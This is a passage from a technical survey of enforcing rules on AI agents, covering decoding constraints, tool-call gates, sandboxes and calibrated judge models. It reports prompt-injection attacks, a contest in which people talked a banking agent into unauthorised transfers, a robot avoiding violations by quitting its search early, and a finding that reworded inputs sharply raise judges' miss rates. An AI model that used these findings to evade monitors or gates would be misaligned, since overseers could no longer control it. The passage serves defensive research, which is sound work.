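The tests covered three robot models in simulated homes, with 200 episodes for each combination of model, rule and method. When the rule was to avoid forbidden zones, the unconstrained robots complied in 72% to 77% of episodes, those using the hard version in 100%, and those using the soft version in 83% to 93%. Across the two rules tested, the task completion rate was 1.5 to 5 percentage points higher with the soft version than with the hard one. This may be a good trade when the rule is a preference, such as keeping a robot off the carpet, but not when the rule must always hold, such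 as a payment cap.

The SafeDec experiments also included a filter that replaced any forbidden action with a turn on the spot. Like the hard mask, the filter complied in 100% of episodes, but its task success rate was 0.5 to 5 percentage points lower because the mask lets the robot choose its next-best permitted action. As with Agent-C, intervening during decoding improved task success rather than compliance.

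A robot can also reduce its violations by doing less. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a soft method based on SafeDec in six settings. The method lowered a measure of safety violations by 36% to 88%, but task completion rates fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points and episodes were shorter. In one example, a robot looking for an apple avoided most collisions by ending its search early.

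One method acts only when there are signs of trouble, such as a robot repeating a move that has just failed. It then re-ranks up to 13 candidate actions, partly by how likely each is to leave a safe way to finish the task. This reduced the safety measure by only 1.9–57.5%, but task success stayed within 2.5 points of the unmodified robot's. The method guarantees nothing, since it can miss a dead end or rank the candidates wrongly.

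*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) shows that a guarantee against dead ends requires looking ahead. Its rules include deadlines, such as reaching a charger within 60 steps. Moving away from the charger at step 50 breaks no rule immediately, but it may make the deadline impossible to meet. For each possible action, the system therefore simulates the rest of the period under a second controller designed only to satisfy the rule, and removes the action if even that controller would fail.

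In six combinations of robot model and controller, the robots satisfied a rule of this kind in all 200 simulated runs, while the unmodified robots never did. The effect on the main task varied widely. One model's success rate fell from 81.5% to 59% with one of the controllers, and another's fell only from 100% to 99%. The guarantee holds only if the simulation predicts the robot's movements exactly and the second controller can satisfy the rule from the starting position.

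### Facts and meanings outside the trace

Many rules depend on facts that are not in the trace, and Agent-C can look some of them up. In another τ-bench case, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions included the rule. Agent-C read the original payment method from the shop's database and blocked the refund.

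The assistant's daily payment cap would also need a look-up, because each of Agent-C's predicates relates at most two calls and so can't add up a day's payments. A developer could write a function that returns the total so far.

Such look-ups are reliable only if nothing else changes the data between the check and the action. Kamath and colleagues assume this, but it may not hold for the revocation rule, because the user can revoke access at any moment. If the user does so just after the look-up, the email still goes out.

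Other facts are not in any database the software can read. The authentication rule confirms that someone supplied the email address on Sofia Li's account, but not that this person is Sofia Li. Likewise, checking a payment's recipient and amount cannot confirm that Dana did the repair.

The formula may also differ from the rule people had in mind. For example, the published Agent-C formula treats a refund as going to a gift card if the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card". The shop's policy also requires the card to already be on the customer's account, which this condition alone doesn't check.

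Translating rules automatically may introduce more such errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Kamath and colleagues had better results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules for Agent-C. With Qwen3-8B, compliance and task success matched those of the handwritten rules, but they tested only one policy document, and the generated rules contained unnecessary checks. SELP (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a system that plans tasks for robots, generates several formulas from each instruction, groups the equivalent ones and uses the largest group. This removes occasional errors but not a misreading shared by most of the formulas.

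Rules about meaning are the hardest to enforce during decoding. Agent-C's language can compare values, measure the length of a text and search it for a phrase, so it could block an email that contains a known account number. But it cannot recognise that "the tenant upstairs who has just come home from surgery" reveals something private. A developer could have a judge score the email as the model writes it, but the assurance would then depend on how often the judge misses a violation.

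## When can a check before an action be certain?

A gate checks complete tool calls before they run, so it needs no token scores and works with any model. The check can be certain if every violation of the rule happens at a definite step and the gate has the information needed to identify that step. Many rules about money, permissions and the order of actions meet both conditions, but for rules about meaning the gate usually lacks the necessary information.

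### Violations that happen at a definite step

Suppose the daily cap is $500, and the assistant pays Dana $450 in the morning and $100 in the afternoon. Nothing it does later can make this trace comply. A finite sequence of actions that breaks a policy no matter what follows is a *bad prefix*. A policy is a *safety property* if every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix. The term has little to do with harm, since a ban on emails longer than 100 words is also a safety property. A *good prefix* is a sequence that the assistant can still continue without breaking the policy.

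The assistant's three rules are all safety properties. "The assistant eventually answers every email" is not one, because however long an email has gone unanswered, the assistant could still answer it.

Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that an *execution monitor*, which watches a program and halts it before a forbidden step, can enforce only safety properties. Ray adapted this result to agents in a July 2026 theory of gates. An agent's gate refuses a single action and lets the agent continue. It cannot undo an action that has already run, and it must handle an unlimited variety of names and amounts.

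Ray shows that the policies a gate can enforce while being both sound (it lets no violation through) and transparent (it never interferes with a compliant agent) are exactly the safety properties whose good prefixes it can recognise, provided the policy allows at least one trace. What a gate can recognise depends on its memory. In the main theorem, the gate has a fixed number of states, a few stored values and a set of counters, such as one for each recipient and day. It can also query outside sources for yes-or-no facts, which the theorem assumes are always correct. A gate that can run any program can enforce every safety property for which some algorithm can identify the good prefixes.

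One half of the proof builds the gate. The gate allows a proposed action exactly when the trace so far plus that action is a good prefix. A blocked action has no effect, so the trace stays good whatever the model proposes. A trace can violate a safety property only by having a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never blocks an action in one.

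The other half shows that no other policy is enforceable. If a policy is not a safety property, some forbidden trace *x* has no bad prefix, so every beginning of *x* is also the beginning of some allowed trace. Suppose the model proposes the actions of *x* one by one. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would on an allowed trace that starts the same way, so a transparent gate must allow the action. It therefore allows all of *x*, which breaks the policy, so the gate is not sound.

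The gate must also be able to recognise good prefixes, because it lets a whole sequence through if and only if the sequence is a good prefix. Ray shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it decides at random or substitutes one action for another.

### Payments that must eventually be confirmed

Ray's example of a rule that no such gate can enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate blocks a payment, it may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money will already be gone. Agent-C's `After` rules have the same weakness.

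An *edit automaton*, a more powerful monitor that Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, can enforce this rule by holding each payment in a buffer and releasing it only when the confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait and the confirmation does not depend on the payment. The user's approval meets the second condition, but a bank's receipt does not, because the bank issues it only after the money has moved. Cordon's queue for outgoing messages also relies on being able to delay actions.

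Designers can often replace such a rule with one that a gate can enforce. "The user confirms each payment before it goes out" is a safety property, since an unconfirmed payment is a violation as soon as it happens. "After a payment, the assistant does nothing else until it has confirmed the payment" is also a safety property. The gate enforces this second rule by refusing every action except the confirmation, though it cannot make the model confirm the payment.

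### Whether a rule can ever apply

A developer with fifty rules might want software to check whether the rules can ever block anything, since a mistake in a condition could make them useless. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rule language is rich enough. A language with two counters that can go up and down, and conditions that test whether each counter is zero, is rich enough because it can simulate any computer program. A developer could therefore write a rule set that blocks an action exactly when a given program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

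An allowance that shrinks with each payment and grows with each refund is a counter of this kind. The question becomes decidable if counters can only increase, each condition compares one counter with a fixed number, and the counters for different recipients do not interact. Software can then answer it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rule set.

Two simplifications make this possible. First, once Dana's total has passed $500, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis only has to distinguish finitely many values for each counter. Second, the same rule applies to every recipient, so analysing one is enough. If conditions could compare two rising counters, the problem would return, because their difference can go up and down.

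The payment cap and the revocation rule are both in the decidable class. Undecidability only affects analyzing rules in advance, because a running gate just updates its counters and checks the next action.

### Rules about one call at a time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has three main parts. The *trigger* names the event that activates the rule, *check* gives the conditions under which it applies, and *enforce* gives the response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The proposed transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the agent pauses and asks the user.

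A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model re-examine the plan. A rule that uses a model is only as reliable as that model.

In tests with agents that write and run code, AgentSpec's rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions. They also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of household-robot tasks. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the household hazards.

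Whether a check is exact depends on what it compares the call with. *Look Before You Leap* tested a checker for faulty shell commands on 9,930 commands. Two of its checks use the shell to test whether the command parses and whether the program exists. They caught half of the faulty commands and never rejected a valid one, because the shell itself determines both. Adding a check that compared each command's options with the program's help text raised the share caught to 95.8%, but the checker then rejected 10% of valid commands because its list of options was incomplete.

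A check can also be exact and still let an agent change the wrong record. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, ran 25 trials of an assistant in a deployed business application. With several of the assistant's own safety layers switched off, the application's built-in checks caught most violations, but the assistant changed the wrong record twice. The checks allowed this because the user had permission to make such changes and the requests were well formed. The full system asks the user to choose between similar records and to confirm sensitive changes. It made no unsafe changes and completed 23 of the 25 tasks, compared with 17 for the reduced version.

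### Granting only the permissions a task needs

AgentSpec lets an agent do anything that no rule restricts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks any tool call that no rule allows, following the principle of *least privilege*, which says that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the arguments.

Because each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the rules. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

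1. Before the agent has read anything from outside, the model writes a first policy from the user's request. It allows the agent to search for Alice's email and nothing else.
2. For each call, Progent tests the "forbid" rules for that tool and then the "allow" rules. If it blocks a call, it tells the agent why.
3. Alice's list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the messaging service Slack. The model proposes a new policy that includes the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
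4. The solver Z3, which Agent-C also uses, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does not, the update takes effect immediately. If it does, as here, the update needs approval.
5. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read is called *prompt injection*. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing email, the solver detects the new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

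If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update to P′ takes effect without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver decides well. The approver can be a person, a set of rules or a setting that accepts everything.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set the approver to accept every expansion, so the guarantee offered no protection and the low rate shows how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person each time might be practical.

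Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task requires. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, text on a web page could lead the agent to choose the attacker's kettle over better ones.

### Tracking where information came from

A rule about single calls also cannot stop the leak in the Cordon example, because the gate needs to know where the posted summary came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate called FORGE that keeps this history. (Its earlier name was PCAS.)

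FORGE records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that it may have influenced. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a database language in which a rule can refer to itself. One rule blocks an action *a* that sends data outside if it depends on both untrusted and sensitive material:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)`

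An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrets spread in the same way. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction, then an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside:

1. FORGE pauses the call before the email goes out.
2. It collects the facts about the call, the identity behind it and all the earlier events that may have influenced it.
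3. The Datalog engine derives everything that follows from these facts. Here it traces the email back to both the document and the file.
4. The engine therefore derives `Deny`, which overrides any rule that would allow the email. FORGE blocks the email and gives the agent the reason.

Step 3 always finishes because Datalog rules of this kind have a definite answer on any finite set of facts. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are correct.

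FORGE cannot inspect the model to determine which messages influenced an email, so it treats each output as depending on everything in the context. As a result, it can block harmless actions. For example, once an agent has read both an untrusted document and a secret, it cannot email an outsider about anything, even the weather.

On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent that already had a prompt-based defence reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, the agent completed only 33.2% of them. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where the rules concern refunds and bookings, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. According to Uchibeke, the PCAS version raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%, with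 no violations in the runs it monitored.

### Separating the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) designed CaMeL so that untrusted text cannot change the agent's plan at all. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it divides the work between two models. Suppose the user writes "pay Dana the amount on the latest invoice":

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and calls `transfer` with Dana as the recipient.
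2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the amount, it gives the invoice to a second model, which cannot call tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer as a value and does not pass it to the planning model as an instruction.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before the transfer, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies it.

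If the invoice says "pay Mallory instead", nothing changes, because the program already names Dana. But the attacker can still change the amount to $5,000, because the program takes it from the invoice. This is why CaMeL needs the tags, which let a policy refuse, for example, any transfer whose amount comes from an unknown sender's email.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python, such as variables whose type can change, make it hard to prove anything about a program before it runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, avoid this problem by having agents write code in a safe subset of Scala 3, where the compiler can track which resources each piece of code may use.

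The TACIT system puts sensitive data in a container. Code can transform the contents only with functions that have no access to files, the network or any other outside resource. If a function would write the contents to a file, the compiler rejects the program before it runs. The agent can therefore have a secret contract summarised but cannot send the text anywhere. The guarantee assumes that the compiler, the library and the software that runs the code are all correct. If a model processes the secret text, users must trust that model too.

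### Proving that the gate is correct

A gate is itself software, and a bug in it could let a forbidden call through. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, which appeared in November, wrote a gate and its policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of the following hold:

- At least one rule permits the action.
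- The call meets every requirement that applies, such as the customer's confirmation of this exact exchange.
- No rule forbids it.
- No check has failed because data was missing or malformed.

Rules can refer to the past. For example, a rule can require the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of each rule in a temporal logic, separately from the code that evaluates it. They prove that the code allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. The computer checks the proof once, when a developer builds the policy, so this check adds no time to each call.

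LeanGuard also records each approved call before the tool runs, so two simultaneous payments cannot together exceed the cap. If a payment's outcome is unknown, its amount still counts against the cap.

The proof does not cover whether the rules match what people intended. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from the benchmark's written policies, then corrected the draft by hand. Like FORGE's guarantee, LeanGuard's requires that every relevant call passes through the gate and that the information about the outside world is accurate.

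On τ²-bench, agents without a gate made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With LeanGuard as the gate, they made none. Task success fell slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when LeanGuard's messages named the rule the agent had broken. It fell to 68.9% when the messages reported only that the call had not run.

LeanGuard can also search for a nearby call that the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can suggest 40, provided the task permits a smaller amount. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on past denials, and it found a provably acceptable alternative for 88 of the 252 caused by an argument's value.

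In a separate test of prompt injection, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the policy allowed the agents only to read, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require the agent to change anything. On those tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 75%.

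LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot prevent harm done by the agent's words. In customer service and travel, such attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

### The Open Agent Passport test

The Open Agent Passport is another gate that grants each agent a limited set of permissions. A signed file, the passport, lists what the agent may do and sets limits such as a maximum payment. For each call, the gate checks that the passport is valid, that it covers this kind of action and that the amount and recipient are within its limits. The gate refuses the call if the passport is missing or expired. Uchibeke measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision.

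In Uchibeke's bounty contest, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one.

This comparison is weak evidence of how well the gate separates good payments from bad ones. The permissive policy allowed large payments to any merchant, while the restrictive one gave the agent no capabilities and set a limit of $0. A gate that refuses every transfer will stop the unauthorised ones, and Uchibeke reports no results for legitimate payments. Participants chose which level to play, so the attackers may also have differed between levels. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the product.

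The contest is better evidence that persuading the model does not change what the gate allows. In multiple sessions, participants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent. The model issued the call, and the gate blocked it because the amount or recipient was outside the limits.

Version 1.0 of the specification checks each call separately, so an agent could exceed an overall limit by making many small payments. Enforcing the assistant's daily cap requires a gate that keeps a running total, which Uchibeke plans for the next version.

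### Sandboxes that block files and network connections

When one of an agent's tools can run programs, a gate on tool calls can inspect the command that starts a program, but not everything the program then does. Uchibeke cites security guidance in which NVIDIA considers controls within the application insufficient for this reason.

A *sandbox* sets limits in the operating system or on the network, where they also apply to any program the agent starts. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, runs the OpenClaw agent in a container that can connect only to listed network addresses and write only to certain files. Another sandbox, ceLLMate, checks the web requests of agents that use a browser. It blocked all 12 simulated prompt injections in a test and made the agents 7% to 15% slower. (Other sandboxes let actions run in a private copy and undo them if necessary.)

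Most sandboxes can distinguish one file or network address from another, but not an acceptable payment from an unacceptable one. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a $100 limit that charges $500 through a payment service it is allowed to contact. The sandbox lets the request through. Similarly, *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message.

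Sandboxes and gates therefore work well together. If the payment assistant can also run shell commands, a sandbox can block its connection to the bank's website. The transfer tool is then the only way to pay, and a gate can enforce the cap there.

### How many rules can be exact

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many written requirements ordinary code could enforce. They used the rules for a customer service assistant, an in-car assistant and an assistant that manages medical records. After setting aside statements that the agent's behaviour could not affect, they judged 93 of 126 requirements (74%) to be enforceable.

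| Assistant | Enforceable requirements |
|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 |
| In-car voice assistant (CAR-bench) | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 34 of 57 |

For assistants like these, most of the benefit comes from simple checks of a kind that programmers have written for decades. Before cancelling a ticket, for example, the software can compare the customer's identity with the name on the ticket. Only 5 of the 93 requirements needed rules about the order of actions or the flow of information.

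The remaining requirements included rules about tone, bans on making things up, set procedures for conversations and conditions that need common sense. One rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. A gate can instead block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

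The 74% comes from benchmarks, none of which was a company's actual rulebook, and language models wrote the medical requirements. All three assistants also have a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. The share is probably lower for a general-purpose assistant, because its designers cannot list in advance everything it might do. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, only seven stated rules precise enough to verify, and only one of those concerned general-purpose agents.

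When rules that could be checked exactly were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Exact checks eliminated these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more.

### The assistant's three rules at the gate

Suppose the email and payment assistant has already paid Dana $450 of today's $500. The accountant is on the approved list for personal data, and Luis is not. The gate handles the next few events as follows.

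| Event | What the gate checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Dana $50 | 450 + 50 ≤ 500 | Allow, and record a total of $500 |
| Pay Dana $20 | 500 + 20 > 500 | Block, and leave the total at $500 |
| Pay Luis $20 | 0 + 20 ≤ 500 | Allow, and record a total of $20 for Luis |
| Email the accountant about a tenant's surgery | The accountant is on the approved list | Allow, whatever the text contains |
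| Email Luis about the same tenant | Luis is not on the list, so the text matters | Cannot decide without a judgement about the text |
| The user revokes access | Nothing | Set the revocation bit |
| Email the accountant again | The revocation bit is set | Block |

The gate can enforce the payment cap and the revocation rule exactly. Someone still has to decide what the rules mean, for example whether "sends nothing further" also prohibits payments.

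The personal-data rule is also a safety property, so Ray's theorem applies to it. But the theorem assumes the gate can look up whether a text contains personal data, and no exact source for that fact exists. A designer who wants certainty has to settle for a stricter rule, such as allowing email only to approved recipients, which a grammar can enforce during decoding.

Another option is to label sources such as medical letters and the address book as personal, and track their influence as FORGE does. The gate then blocks any email to Luis that may depend on a labelled source. The assistant can write freely to Luis until it reads one of these sources. This approach fails if the labels are incomplete. For example, if the user typed the news about the tenant's surgery into the chat, and the chat isn't labelled, the gate lets the email through.

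## What can a fallible judge promise before an action?

The assistant's gate needs a judge to decide whether an email to Luis about a tenant's surgery may go out. Designers use small trained classifiers, general language models and people as judges. Such a gate can offer a statistical guarantee, but tightening that guarantee means blocking more harmless emails.

### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

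Suppose a judge gives every email a high, medium or low score, and engineers know how often each score occurs. (The figures are invented.)

| Score | Share of violating emails | Share of compliant emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

A gate that blocks only high scores has a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 5%. If it blocks medium scores too, the miss rate falls to 10% and the false-block rate rises to 30%. To catch the remaining violations, it has to block everything. The gate can also achieve rates in between by randomizing. For example, blocking a random half of the medium-scoring emails gives a miss rate of 25% and a false-block rate of 17.5%. Statisticians call the curve that plots this trade-off an ROC curve.

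No other use of the scores does better. Each ratio compares the violations a gate catches by blocking a score with the compliant emails it loses. A gate loses the fewest compliant emails for any given share of violations caught if it blocks the score with the highest ratio first and works down. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that this ordering is optimal for any test that decides between two possibilities, and Ray applies the result to gates. If the software around a judge receives only the score, it can only choose how often to block each score, however elaborate it is, and the curve already includes the best of those choices.

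Additional information can improve the curve. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and showed the judges two versions of each, with identical calls and wording, but with the instruction coming from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that sees only the call cannot tell the versions apart. When the source was visible, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the two versions equally in the rest, so the benefit also depends on the judge's ability to use the information.

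Mouzouni shows that asking the same judge repeatedly averages out its random variation but not its systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers. The agent's own confidence is not a reliable substitute for a judge. Lin and colleagues recorded runs of up to 50 steps with four models and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

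### How well model judges perform

A classifier built for one kind of harm may work poorly on another. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in Ray's set of 60 tool calls and blocked 9% of the compliant calls. On AgentDojo's instructions, it caught only 54% of the violations and blocked 10% of the compliant ones.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents judges trained to assess agents. They have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and read the record of a whole run, because a harmless final reply can follow an unsafe step. After training on about 1,000 examples, they performed comparably to GPT-5.4. When protecting the OpenClaw agent, the judge examines the run before the agent delivers its final response, so it can block that response but not the tool calls that have already run.

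Of the 1,000 runs in the judges' main benchmark, 497 are unsafe. Violations are usually much rarer in deployment, so a larger share of a judge's blocks there are mistakes. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 calls break a policy, and the judge misses 10% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant calls. It blocks 90 violations and 4,995 compliant calls, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes.

The miss rate of the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode depends strongly on the test cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's figures of a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate on production traffic. The paper's own test used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because the classifier did not check file edits. On synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the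 classifier more context about the code and data it protects.

Sometimes a system does well on a test even though its judge contributes little. Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the judge to stop.

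### Setting the threshold from known violations

To calibrate a judge for a single action with a risk limit of 5%, engineers can collect 19 violating emails, have the judge score them and set the threshold at the lowest score. The gate then blocks any email that scores at or above the threshold.

If the next violating email is exchangeable with the 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It gets past the gate only if it ranks lowest, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. This method, called *conformal calibration*, works for any judge because the argument uses only the ranking of the scores.

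With n known violations and a limit of τ per action, engineers calculate

k = (n + 1) × τ, rounded down,

and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. A new violation gets through only if it ranks among the lowest k of n + 1, so its chance of doing so is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ.

Ray divides the total risk limit δ equally among the H steps of an episode, so the limit for each step is τ = δ/H.

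If k rounds down to zero, no threshold qualifies, and the method can certify only a gate that blocks everything. To avoid this, engineers need at least H/δ − 1 violations.

| Steps per episode | Risk limit per episode | Limit per step | Known violations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 50 | 1% | 0.02% | 4,999 |

Keeping the risk of a 50-step episode within 5% therefore requires 999 known violations, however good the judge is. Even then, the gate may be of little use. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so a single violation that the judge scores as harmless, such as an oddly worded email, can force the gate to block almost everything. With 1,999, engineers can use the second-lowest score instead.

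Calibrating on 999 violations also gives a weaker guarantee than catching roughly 3,000 violations in a row, which would show with 95% confidence that a judge misses no more than 0.1%. Calibration controls only the average miss rate over possible samples. If engineers set the threshold at the lowest of the 999 scores, the true miss rate will exceed 0.1% for about 37% of possible samples and 0.3% for about 5%.

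Dividing the risk equally among the steps also gives a looser bound than necessary if a judge tends to make its mistakes in the same episodes. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With enough data on both stages together, Li obtained a bound 13.7% tighter than dividing the risk did. When Li instead combined separate certificates for each stage with a limit on how often their errors coincide, the improvement averaged only 0.6%.

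### Why all 23 judges blocked everything

In Ray's calibration experiment with AgentDojo, a 5% limit led all 23 judges to block everything, even though the limit applied to single actions. Ray repeatedly split the benchmark's 35 violations in half, calibrated each judge on one half and tested it on the other.

An even split gives halves of 17 and 18 violations. For the larger half, (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero. Both halves fall short of the 19 violations that a 5% limit requires, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything. The sample was too small for this result to be evidence about the quality of the judges.

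Raising the limit to 10% makes k equal to 1 for both halves. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate then missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions. At a limit of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range extended to 26.4%, so the data were not enough to confirm that the gate met the limit.

A judge that separates safe from unsafe actions well can meet the same guarantee with far fewer false blocks. On Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, with a 10% limit per action, a 3-billion-parameter judge had a false-block rate of 58%, while a 7-billion-parameter judge had a rate of 3%. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, was barely better than chance and blocked everything.

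Ray also proves a version of the guarantee for whole episodes. An episode counts as a miss if any violation in it scores below the threshold, so engineers do not have to divide the risk by the number of steps. As few as 19 episodes can then support a 5% limit. But the recorded episodes must resemble future episodes from beginning to end, which is difficult to arrange because a gate changes what the agent does next.

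### What changes when the gate is switched on

Ray measured this effect by running a small agent, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, through AgentDojo with and without a gate. Each condition included 949 episodes in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data. The judges were Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
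| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped far more attacks because its gate blocked far more calls. A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many attacks. Ray did not test one, so it is unclear how much the judge itself contributed. The larger judge's improvement was not statistically significant across the benchmark.

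The drawback of gating was clearest in the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 episodes. No attack succeeded there even without a gate. The smaller judge's gate still blocked 85% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The gate also caused some attacks to succeed. Ray reran 389 episodes in pairs, with and without the gate, using the smaller judge. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 pairs and only with it in 5. In those 5, the agent took a different route after a block and met an attack it would otherwise have avoided. With the larger judge, the counts were 29 and 22.

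Records of ungated runs cannot predict such effects because they do not show how an agent responds to a block. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that each take two steps. Half of their first actions are violations, and the judge's score does not help identify them. If the gate allows the first action, both agents take a harmless second action, so their ungated records look the same.

The agents differ only in what they propose after a block. One always proposes a harmless action, while the other proposes a new action that is a violation half the time. A gate that must let no violation through has to block the first agent once and the second agent twice. On average, it blocks 0.5 compliant actions per episode with the first agent and 1 with the second. Engineers could not use the ungated records and the judge's scores to predict which average they would get.

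A gate can block fewer compliant proposals at the same risk if it uses the scores of proposals it has already blocked. In another of Ray's models, the agent makes a second proposal after a block, and the judge gives all of these second proposals the same score. But the second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first had a high score, and 2% of the time if the first had a low score. With the risk limited to 5%, the best gate that uses the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

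### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Calibration can also fail without any reaction from the agent. Li calibrated traffic classifiers on one dataset and applied them to real traffic from another. Each classifier was supposed to return a set of labels containing the right one at least 90% of the time. The sets did not contain the right label in any of the 12 tests, even though the classifier's single best guess was right up to 78% of the time. Accuracy on new data therefore does not show that a calibrated threshold still works. Li found that at least 96% of the sets were empty, a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct labels.

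Attackers can cause a similar failure deliberately. If they can influence the text that a judge reads, new violations no longer resemble the calibration sample. When Ray altered this text without changing the underlying instructions, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, Ray's bound for an episode becomes

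P(unsafe episode) ≤ δ + H × η.

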